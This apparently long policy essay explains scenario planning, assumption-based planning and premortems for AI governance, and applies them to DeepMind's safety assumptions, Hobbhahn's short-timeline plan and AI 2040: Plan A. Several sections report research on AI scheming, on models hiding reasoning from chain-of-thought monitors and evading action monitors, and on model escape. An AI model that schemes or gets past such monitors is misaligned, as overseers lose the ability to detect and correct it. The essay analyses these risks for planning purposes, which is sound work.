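| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress and concentration of developers, with nine factors underneath | Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings | Likelihoods; detailed effects on particular industries |
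| Barnett and Scher | How governments respond | A global halt, an American national project, light regulation, mutual threats of sabotage | A future in which AI progress stalls for technical reasons |
| Convergence Analysis | Whatever the planner chooses, such as timing or the difficulty of alignment | Methods and small example grids | Finished stories |

The British set started with five axes in 2023. Combining the two extremes of each gave 32 scenarios. Analysts removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science made job displacement a separate sixth axis and scored each axis from 1 to 5, which would allow 15,625 combinations. The 2026 edition still has five scenarios. Four are revisions of earlier ones, and the office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, for balance.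 The first edition had deliberately excluded largely benign futures because its purpose was to give policymakers problems to solve.

Five worlds cannot cover every important combination. AI surpasses human experts across the board only in Take-Off, where it also has hidden goals. Officials therefore cannot use the set to explore what would happen if an equally capable AI obeyed its owners perfectly, although such an AI might be the easiest way for a small group to seize power. Transformation Economy comes closest, but its AI only matches most humans.

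The low end of the capability axis also quickly became outdated. At that end, AI in 2030 still "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Three months after the scenarios came out, OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Slow Burn and Open Frontier are both at the low end, so they need revising, at least for mathematics. A slowdown could still happen, but it would have to start from a higher level of capability.

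The European team treated job losses as a consequence of other factors and did not give them an axis. That makes sense for a set of scenarios about governing advanced AI, but less so if employment and tax officials will also use it. The team also left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because it thought misuse more relevant to policy. This omission favours restricting open models, which matters to anyone using the set to decide whether to do so.

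Its paired endings show how much can depend on one event. In Plateau, a leading company gambles in 2027 on a training run five times larger than any before. If the run disappoints, investment collapses but cheap, useful AI tools spread. If it succeeds, rivals learn the method, one of them releases an open version, and outsiders remove its safeguards and use it for hacking. A government that had built its public services on open models would be pleased with that choice in the first ending but might regret it in the second.

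Barnett and Scher openly favour one of their four scenarios, building the means to halt AI worldwide and then using them. They rate its risks of losing control, misuse and war as low, and its risk of locking in harmful values or a global dictatorship as medium. They rate the American national project as high risk on everything except misuse. These are their own judgements, and they rest on MIRI's pessimism about superintelligence. Their scenarios are really strategies, so they help planners compare destinations but do not show how a halt would fare if, for example, AI progress stalled or the rivalry between America and China got much worse. A planner could find out by testing the four strategies against the British or European scenarios.

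### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

Neither the British nor the European set gives likelihoods. The April 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues helps explain why reliable estimates are hard to get. No AGI forecast has yet come due, so nobody can check who is good at making them. One analysis of 95 past predictions about AI could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts. Tests of AI ability often stop being informative within two years because the best models all score near the top. Small teams or individuals built the most influential forecasting models, and nobody has systematically replicated them.

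Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would have major consequences and would be hard to handle. On this view, AI planners should choose scenarios by the same criteria, giving priority to those nobody has prepared for.

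The review also sorts experts into three camps. Each could supply a scenario, since a strategy that works only if one camp is right is fragile. Some experts expect more computing power and modest improvements to produce AGI by the early 2030s. Others think AGI needs new ideas, which could take until the 2050s or longer. A third group thinks capable AI may come soon but the economy will change slowly.

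The review covers forecasting in much more depth than whether scenarios help people plan. It is not a systematic review, and language models drafted most of the text, which RAND researchers then checked and revised. It largely assumes that investment and progress will continue, and does not develop a scenario in which they stagnate. The Slow Burn and Plateau scenarios are useful partly because they fill that gap.

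### Who chooses the scenarios

A strategy can do well in every scenario and still be weak if the scenarios are too similar. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios to guide national emergency preparations. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. None was an industrial accident. Drafts of the scenarios were already in use when Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people.

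The officials had not forgotten hurricanes, and there was a case for emphasising attacks. Emergency services had little practice with nerve gas or anthrax, and some preparations, such as evacuation plans and field hospitals, help in any disaster. But anyone who judged purchases by how many of the 15 scenarios they helped with would have favoured equipment for terrorist attacks, however likely attacks actually were. This is selection bias, in which the way people pick cases distorts the conclusions they draw. People tend to pick futures that resemble the last shock or fall within their own department's responsibilities.

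AI scenario sets have a version of this problem because the same people contribute to several of them. The outside experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and researchers linked to Convergence Analysis. The think tank also excluded people working in the AI industry, to keep the group free of commercial interests. Both choices are reasonable, but they make agreement between the sets weaker evidence than it appears. Adding more scenarios, as in Mengesha and colleagues' library of 28 AI crises, helps only if the new ones differ in kind.

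### Why detailed stories seem likelier

Adding an event to a story can never make the whole story more probable, because everything in the shorter version still has to happen. Yet people often judge the longer version more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high.

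The invasion supplies a reason for the break in relations, and people seem to judge a story's likelihood by how coherent it is instead of by how many things must happen for it to come true. They also tend to think an outcome is more likely when it is easy to imagine. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to picture either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Afterwards, they thought the outcome they had pictured was more likely.

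A good AI scenario includes specific details, such as a company, a month and a stolen model, and shows how each event causes the next. These details let officials test a policy against the scenario, but they can also lead officials to believe that it will happen.

### What scenarios do to judgement

Paul Schoemaker, a management researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, thought this weakness could be useful. People are usually overconfident, so a story that makes an unusual future feel possible might correct them. In experiments published in 1993, he asked business students for ranges they were confident would contain some uncertain quantity. Working with scenarios generally widened their ranges. For AI that would probably be an improvement, given how narrow people's ranges were in Carlini's forecasting exercise. However, a wider range is not always better, and someone already cautious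 could become too unsure to act.

In an experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are presented as gains rather than losses. It also improved the students' decisions on the researchers' measure of quality. This is encouraging, but the students were working on an exercise and did not have to live with their decisions.

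The main evidence against scenarios comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists to work through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. As they broke the possibilities down into more detailed stories, they gave too much probability to too many of them, and the totals exceeded 100%. Drawing on many ideas instead of one big theory usually made experts better forecasters, but it also made them more prone to this error, because they could see how almost any story might come true.

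The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The official then reads four stories, about loss of control, an engineered pandemic, a war and a coup, and might put the chances of these events at 5%, 4%, 4% and 3%. If no two can happen together, the total is now 16%, although the official has learned only how each might unfold.

The favourable and unfavourable results are fairly consistent, since scenarios make unusual futures seem more likely. This helps people whose ranges are too narrow but harms people who need probabilities. Planners can therefore use scenarios to test strategies, but they should collect any probabilities beforehand and make them add up to 100%, including an option for "none of these". They cannot assign such probabilities to the five British worlds as written, because the Government Office for Science expects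 the real future to mix elements of several. They would have to ask about something narrower, such as whether AI will outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030.

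## Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

Assumption-based planning starts with the plan. Planners list what has to be true for it to work, then prepare for the assumptions that could turn out false. Scenario planners instead start with the outside world and ask how a plan would fare in it.

James Dewar and other RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning while helping the US Army plan 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends, which tends to produce a believable future with a smooth path to it, but then the Soviet bloc collapsed. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) recommend starting from what planners already take for granted, because planners can find that out.

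### The five steps

Dewar, in a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the steps with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio.

1. List the assumptions. The guest is free on Friday, the restaurant has a table outside, the evening is dry, and the car starts.
2. Mark the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. It is vulnerable if something that could plausibly happen within the plan's lifetime would make it false. The guest's being free is load-bearing for any dinner, but it is more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday.
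3. Give each of these a signpost, an observable sign that it is failing. A forecast of rain on Friday morning is one.
4. Find a shaping action, which helps keep the assumption true. If the car has been unreliable, the host can have a mechanic repair it.
5. Find a hedging action, which prepares for the assumption to fail anyway. The host can ask a neighbour today about borrowing a car on Friday.

Shaping actions can't influence some assumptions, such as good weather. Where planners would welcome an assumption's failure, they can use a shaping action to try to cause it.

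Not every important assumption is load-bearing. The Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allies, but its operations would have stayed much the same if it had to fight alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because its whole concept would have been in trouble without them.

An assumption is vulnerable if it could fail, even if it probably won't. For decades the U.S. Army assumed it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, American voters demanded a withdrawal, or the threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, although planners would not have picked that as the most plausible of the four. Dewar and colleagues are therefore reluctant to shorten a list of assumptions by dropping those that seem least likely to fail.

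Signposts should be unambiguous and hard to fake, but such signposts are sometimes difficult to find. The Army researchers tried hard to find one for the Army losing its main role in keeping world order, perhaps to the United Nations, but they could not name a single event that would settle the matter.

Shell's planners were more successful. The company was considering a huge platform in the Troll gas field, which made sense only if gas prices held up. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of their oil and gas markets, but a political thaw could let in cheap Soviet gas. The planners worked out what a thaw would require and who might lead it. Their candidates included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as chief economic adviser in 1985.

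### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's concept, eight of them unstated. Looking back at the sample they published, they thought only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing. One of these was that the United States would at least match any enemy's long-range weapons. Planners had presumably thought about the assumptions they wrote down, so the dangerous ones were more likely to be among those they hadn't.

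One way to find a plan's assumptions is to look at the choices in it. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals little, because every army wants that. But an army that stresses attack over defence must believe something about the world that makes attack the better choice. Gaps can also reveal assumptions. If a plan relies on a weapon and includes no fallback in case it fails, its writers probably assume it will work.

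Dewar also recommends showing newcomers a list of assumptions and telling them that these are all the load-bearing ones the planners could think of, which encourages them to add obvious ones the planners missed. For the Army project, the researchers asked 16 people to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. They could ask only ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, showed what they thought might have changed.

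Planning can create new assumptions. Dewar describes a company that responds to a cheaper rival by rebuilding its factories in a novel way. The managers have studied the rival closely, but in their enthusiasm they may not notice that their plan also depends on interest rates staying stable for three years.

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure, the *key assumptions check*. The US government's manual *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) tells analysts to write down their current conclusion and list every premise behind it, stated or unstated. They then ask why each premise must be true and what would make it false, and keep only those that must be true for the conclusion to hold.

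The manual's example is the hunt for the Washington-area sniper in October 2002. Investigators thought they were looking for a white man with military training who was acting alone and driving a white van. Checking these beliefs one at a time shows that some were weak. Eyewitnesses had reported the van, for instance, but the area was full of white vans. The killers turned out to be two black men in a dark blue car. The check might have kept police from concentrating on vans. But people can examine an assumption properly and still get it wrong, as in the manual's worked answer, which still rates a lone sniper as highly likely.

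There is little evidence that assumption-based planning improves plans. Dewar admits that surprises that never happened are hard to count, and offers cases instead. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be counting on the economic boom to continue. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar reports that a typical exercise turns up one or two hidden assumptions like this. If so, the method is useful, but Dewar invented it and is not an independent source.

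### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from misuse and from AI that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. They state five core assumptions:

- Developers will keep building AI broadly as they do now, by applying more computing power, more data and better algorithms to learning and search.
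- AI progress will not stop at human level.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI that automates research could speed up its own development.
- Capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them.

If DeepMind is wrong that advanced AI could arrive early, surpass human ability or speed up AI research, it will mostly have prepared for a danger that came late or not at all. That would waste effort but would not leave the company unprotected.

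The assumption about current methods could fail in two ways. If current methods stop improving before AI becomes dangerous, much of DeepMind's safety research would no longer be needed, but most of the danger would also go away. If a new method replaces them, Shah and colleagues accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and that they would have to reconsider the whole approach.

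They think a replacement is unlikely by 2030, because current methods have money and expertise behind them and no mature rival. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), the interviewer Daniel Filan suggested a cruder check to Albanie, a co-author who worked mainly on the assumptions. If the current approach has lasted about 12 years, a first guess is that it has a one in 12 chance of ending in any one year, or about a 35% chance over five years. This guess ignores everything except the approach's age, so the true figure may well be lower, but it is still a reason to have some plan for a replacement.

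Albanie also explained how loose this assumption is. It would still hold if developers abandoned the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but not if they built AI by uploading human brains. A loose assumption is less likely to fail, but, as Filan pointed out, it also justifies fewer specific lines of research.

Continuity is the most worrying of the five assumptions, because DeepMind's approach depends on testing each generation of AI before the next one is much more capable. Shah and colleagues assume that progress is smooth relative to computing power and research effort, but not necessarily over time. If AI does more of the research, a year's worth of progress could take a month and still count as continuous.

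Suppose safety checks take 30 days, and each doubling of research effort takes half as long as the one before: 180 days, then 90, 45 and 22. The checks fit within the first three doublings but not the fourth. When Filan pressed Albanie on this, Albanie replied that AI would have to do much of the safety work, and that development would have to stop if the checks could not keep up. So the approach also depends on a company being willing to stop during a race, which is not one of the five assumptions.

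An outside commentary, *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* (2025), accepts the other four assumptions but calls continuity "scary as all hell". Its author thinks some earlier models, such as GPT-4, already looked like jumps from the outside. Even if capabilities rise smoothly, an AI might suddenly become good enough for some new strategy to work, and the damage from a gradually building risk could then happen all at once. The commentary also objects that DeepMind does not specify how big a jump would break the assumption and has little planned for that case beyond raising the alarm. Somebody needs to decide beforehand who can raise the alarm and what happens next, because there will be strong pressure not to raise it.

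The same commentary adds a sixth assumption, that dangerous capabilities will come from a few large developers. Shah and colleagues mention this elsewhere in their paper but leave it out of the core list. If people could instead produce such capabilities by combining parts that anyone can copy, safeguards on any one part would achieve little.

Filan asked whether writing the assumptions down had changed any plans. Albanie gave no example, but said it made the researchers examine beliefs that had been implicit in their work, ask what evidence supported them, and consider when they would have to abandon them. The list helped outsiders, who could go straight to the weakest assumption and notice that another was missing.

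### Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, considers a tighter deadline in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He asks what an AI company should do if it expects to build, by 2027, an AI that can replace a top AI researcher, and will not accept a delay of more than three months. Some forecasters still expect AI to pass that level in 2027, so the question is still relevant.

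He sets two minimum goals. The company must keep its models from being stolen or escaping. And the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. If people can trust that AI, they can use it to help make the next one safe.

Hobbhahn deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about everything else. He expects no scientific breakthroughs in safety, no major treaties or laws, and no company willing to stop racing. He also admits that parts of the plan clash. A company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay extra for safer designs.

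One commenter on the post objected that planners who assume governments will not react in time leave out work that might make governments react sooner or more sensibly. Governments have changed course abruptly before, as the United States did after the attacks of September 2001, and an AI incident could have a similar effect. Another commenter doubted that companies could resolve the international tensions around AI without governments.

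Not counting on government help is prudent, but Hobbhahn's critics are right that a pessimistic assumption can still lead planners to overlook useful actions. The plan also depends on government more than it appears to. In Hobbhahn's scenario, the American government and military protect the leading AI project from attack. If they failed to, the first of the two minimum goals would be much harder to reach.

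### Signposts and actions for the two plans

The table applies the procedure to two assumptions from each plan. The actions in the top row are Hobbhahn's, and most of the others are illustrations.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can read a model's reasoning (Hobbhahn) | Models solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down | Accept higher costs to keep reasoning readable | Develop safeguards that do not depend on reading it |
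| Capabilities do not jump (DeepMind) | A model does far better than its computing power and research effort would suggest | Scale up in small steps, with tests at each | Agree who can halt development and what happens then |
| Dangerous capabilities come from a few large developers (DeepMind) | Outsiders reproduce one from widely available parts | Protect leading models from theft | Strengthen society's defences, such as the security of power and water systems |
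| Governments do not act in time (Hobbhahn) | Legislators begin serious work on binding rules | Brief officials, to make the assumption fail | Draft rules that a government could adopt quickly |

### Is model reasoning still readable?

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI review another's actions and written reasoning, and stop it before it causes harm. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body.)

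Hobbhahn's plan assumes that a model's written reasoning is readable and reflects why the model acts as it does. As long as this holds, he wants close monitoring to be the main defence. If it fails, he would switch to *control*, meaning safeguards that should work even if the model is scheming and its reasoning reveals nothing. The assumption is load-bearing because its failure would significantly change the plan.

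The assumption that models will reason in readable language is also vulnerable. Hobbhahn worried that developers might adopt designs that reason without words, or that intensive training might lead a model to invent a private language. He wrote that evidence of such a language would significantly change his view.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how AI oversight was likely to change, and warned that its foundations would erode without intervention. AISI then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before their release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

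According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in one test that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best was on problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

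None of this involves a private language, so a planner who watched only for unreadable text would have seen ordinary English and concluded that nothing was wrong, even as models did more of their thinking outside that text. Dewar and colleagues advise recording every distinct way an assumption could fail, which here would have meant adding at least one more signpost.

The assumption has weakened but partly holds. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

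A better signpost may be how a model's ability to work without written reasoning changes with perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) proposes that every leading AI company publish this relationship for its models. Companies can measure perplexity before they finish training a model, so they would get some warning. They would need to set trigger values in advance for how far the numbers should move before they change their main defence.

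The shaping action looks harder than it did in 2025. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Bengio, Bloom, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2025) asked developers to consider how their design choices affect readable reasoning. In his own plan, Hobbhahn suggested that companies accept costs twice as high for ordinary uses, and up to five times as high where the stakes are greatest. But in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text, which is a basic aim of training. They expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. If so, keeping reasoning readable could mean giving up some capability as well as money.

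That makes the hedge more urgent, because a company that waits for monitoring to fail will start too late. Hobbhahn wanted about 100 times as much work on control as researchers were then doing, and such work takes time. The hedge may also be weaker than it appears. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at getting past monitors that check only their actions, so a company that stopped reading models' reasoning and watched only their behaviour could lose both defences at once. Hobbhahn wanted a better version of his plan to combine safeguards that have unrelated weaknesses.

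### The premortem

To find a plan's assumptions, people have to doubt the plan, and in a team that has worked on it for months, doubt can look like disloyalty. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the *premortem* to make doubts easier to raise. Before the plan begins, the leader asks the team to imagine that it has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they run out, and the planners use the list to strengthen the plan. The team usually runs a premortem itself, whereas red-teaming brings in critics to attack the plan.

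In a premortem of Hobbhahn's plan, participants might imagine that it is 2029 and the plan has failed even though the monitoring worked. One person might write that the monitors caught a model scheming and the company used it anyway because a rival was only weeks behind. A commenter on the plan raised a similar possibility. Hobbhahn mentions trustworthy company leaders among his further assumptions but does not develop the point. After the premortem, "the company acts on warnings" would warrant its own row in the table, with a signpost such as managers overruling their safety staff.

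*Future-Back Threat Modeling* (Vu, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for cybersecurity. Planners imagine a serious business loss, look for the beliefs that make it seem under control today, and then test those beliefs against evidence.

People often claim that the premortem makes teams 30% better at spotting what will go wrong. The figure comes from Klein's 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, which cites a 1989 study as showing that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%.

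In *Back to the Future*, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or merely possible. They examined the explanations but did not check whether the reasons people gave were correct, so the study cannot support a claim about accuracy.

Treating an event as certain made a large difference to how people explained it. Their explanations were longer, and a higher proportion of their reasons were specific happenings. Moving the event into the past made little difference. So the leader of a premortem should announce that the plan has failed, rather than ask how it might fail.

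Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for handling an H1N1 flu epidemic and divided them into five groups. One group did a premortem, and the others critiqued the plan, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or served as a comparison group. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than any other method did. This is probably good, since planners are often overconfident, but only if the plan deserved less confidence. The experiment did not test whether people then wrote a better plan.

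## Testing a plan by writing it out year by year

Unlike a premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed, scenario scrutiny has them imagine that it has worked and write a detailed, plausible story of how. If they cannot write one without skipping the hard part or making a rival act against its own interests, the plan needs more work.

The method grew out of a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the story of AI companies that automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the whole thing and did it again. The companies race ahead in the first ending, and everyone dies. The group added a more hopeful ending that branches off from roughly the same events. It was trying to be accurate, and neither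 ending was a recommendation. (2027 was the year its members considered most likely for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.)

Readers therefore learned how things might go wrong but not what to do about it. Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project announced in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* a second scenario, about how the American government should act, and explained that writing it would also test its advice.

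### Asking what happens next

The procedure comes down to a few steps:

1. Write what happens from today until the policy begins.
2. Name the people who carry out the policy and what they do first.
3. Ask what happens next, and keep asking until the danger has passed or the story gets stuck.
4. At each point, check whether anyone could do better for themselves by acting differently. If so, let them, or give a reason why they don't.
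5. Change an assumption and see whether the policy still works. What if alignment is much harder than expected, or the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator?

The fourth step checks whether the world is "in equilibrium". It is mainly meant to catch rivals who cooperate only because the plan needs them to. One reader objected that the check is a bad guide to leaders who act from pride or on a whim. That is a fair warning, but the AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always follow their interests and asks only that the writer explain why when they don't.

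### Faults that a story can expose

Some proposals turn out to contain few specifics when written out year by year. Someone writing the story of "democratic, multinational development of AGI", for example, has to decide which countries vote, what they vote on, and what the losing side does afterward. A supporter who can't answer these questions may have been endorsing democracy in general rather than a particular plan.

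Other plans rely on a bad analogy. Some people recommend retraining workers in response to AGI because governments have often responded to automation that way. Earlier machines, however, did not also take the jobs that displaced workers moved into. In a story where AI can do all office work, retrained workers might move into manual jobs, but AI researchers would soon be working on robots that could do those jobs too.

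A popular goal for American policy is to beat China to AGI. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what America would do in the year or so before China caught up. It could hack Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth. These options lead to very different scenarios, and the goal of beating China does not help anyone choose between them.

Treaty proposals tend to be too optimistic. The writer has the countries sign, then forgets that they were racing each other until then and are probably still looking for a way out of the treaty. A story can also be inconsistent, for example if a policy in one chapter depends on something nobody has built by then.

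Finally, a policy can fail to address the main problem. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses an AI that speeds up its research 50-fold but may be misaligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. If OpenBrain carries on, it could lose control of the AI, and if it stops, it loses its lead. A law that makes AI companies liable for harm might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it hardly affects this choice.

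Supporters of liability could reasonably answer that they are worried about misuse, or that the law is one part of a larger package. In that case, the AI Futures Project suggests looking for a story in which the law does matter and asking how far that story departs from the expected course of events.

The group admits that the method has drawbacks. A story takes much longer to read than a list of principles. Stories also don't give probabilities for events, as in "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", so readers can't tell which events the writer is confident about, or which ones matter, and may end up arguing about trivia. Writers can become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over. They can also become attached to one future, especially since detailed stories seem more likely than they are.

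### What a finished story proves

The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. A good blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but the client can reject a firm that has no blueprint or has designed a building that would collapse.

A coherent story shows that the writers found at least one course of events in which the policy works, and that they noticed no contradiction in it. It does not show that those events are likely, or that another policy wouldn't do better. The writer also plays every part and knows how the story has to end, so a rival government can only make moves that the writer thinks of. (The group's role-play exercises help with this by having different people play the different sides.) Failing to write a plausible story is therefore stronger evidence against a policy than succeeding is for it, although sometimes it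 means only that the writer lacked imagination.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, goes further. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he objects that the level of detail can create a false sense of coherence, and that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The AI Futures Project replies that events will obviously never follow its story exactly and that the value lies in the planning. This is a good reason to write a scenario, but readers who see only the finished version benefit less.

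### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project published its own attempt, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen and five colleagues wrote it, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as hidden chips and economic growth. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In their story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action. The goal of Plan A is to delay it until 2040 and use the time to make it safe and keep any company or government from controlling it alone. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

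Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the story, explains one of its important rules in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). America makes only good decisions, but every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to cheat.

| When | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The new president proposes a deal, and China accepts |
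| 2030 | The systems for monitoring chips are ready |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability, step by step |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts |
| Around 2040 | They judge that AI is fully aligned, and superintelligence follows |

The deal is mostly about chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can restrict sales to licensed customers and send inspectors to the factories. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records help locate the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of them. Each country then moves its chips into licensed data centres, where the other's auditors install equipment that monitors what the chips are doing.

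To deter cheating, each side puts data centres where the other could easily destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. A country that attacked would expect to lose its own data centres in return. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

AI companies also have to publish their research, though not their finished models. Outsiders can then judge whether a system is safe, and dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. Publication also makes research into better algorithms less profitable, because rivals can copy the results. The plan is meant to make progress come mainly from adding chips, because inspectors can count chips and a secret project would lack them.

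During the pause, people use the expert-level AIs to work on alignment without fully trusting them. The AIs stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying an AI out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Once people are confident that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over a few things, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons. Human governments still make ordinary policy.

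*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, notes that even during the slowdown, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The government pays everyone a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Many critics find this growth unbelievable. The case for the deal doesn't depend on growth that fast, but the dividend is partly meant to give the public a reason to keep the deal, so much slower growth would weaken its support.

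### Plans B, C, D and S

The writers also sketch four alternatives, in much less detail.

| Plan | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| B | America sabotages Chinese and other rival projects to gain time | Rivals may retaliate |
| C | American companies spend their lead on safety work | The lead may last only months |
| D | Companies race to superintelligence | Nobody has time to fix serious faults |
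| S | Governments shut down frontier AI development indefinitely | The agreement may break down |

According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the writers consider Plan D the most likely, at 25–50%. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance.

### How writing the story changed the plan

In an early draft, the writers wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. When they reached that point in the story, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into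 production.

Advice about a treaty several years away thus became advice about what to fund now. This is the best evidence so far that scenario scrutiny improves plans, but it is only one case and comes from people who promote the method. Backcasting could have revealed the same need, since MIRI's chain of requirements includes a way for countries to check on each other, but a dated story also shows when the technology must be ready.

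In the story, governments go from early prototypes to a nearly complete count of the world's AI chips in about three years. The system this requires may not be ready in time. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, work on several essential parts, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, had not started or was not on track.

### How likely the deal is to hold

The AI Futures Project estimates the odds of two ways the deal could fail. In a passage that a reader quotes on its blog, it gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. Friedman reports that it also sees a roughly 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years, which in the story means by about 2040.

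The first estimate depends mostly on how many chips a government could hide. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China began a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving America unambiguous evidence. In one branch of the story, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia). The world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research, so the secret project has about 1/200 of the computing power that everyone else uses for research.

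One reader was baffled that this project would need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, when an open race would reach it by 2031. The writers answered that computing power is a key driver of progress. But if someone published a much more efficient algorithm, the project could do more with its hidden chips.

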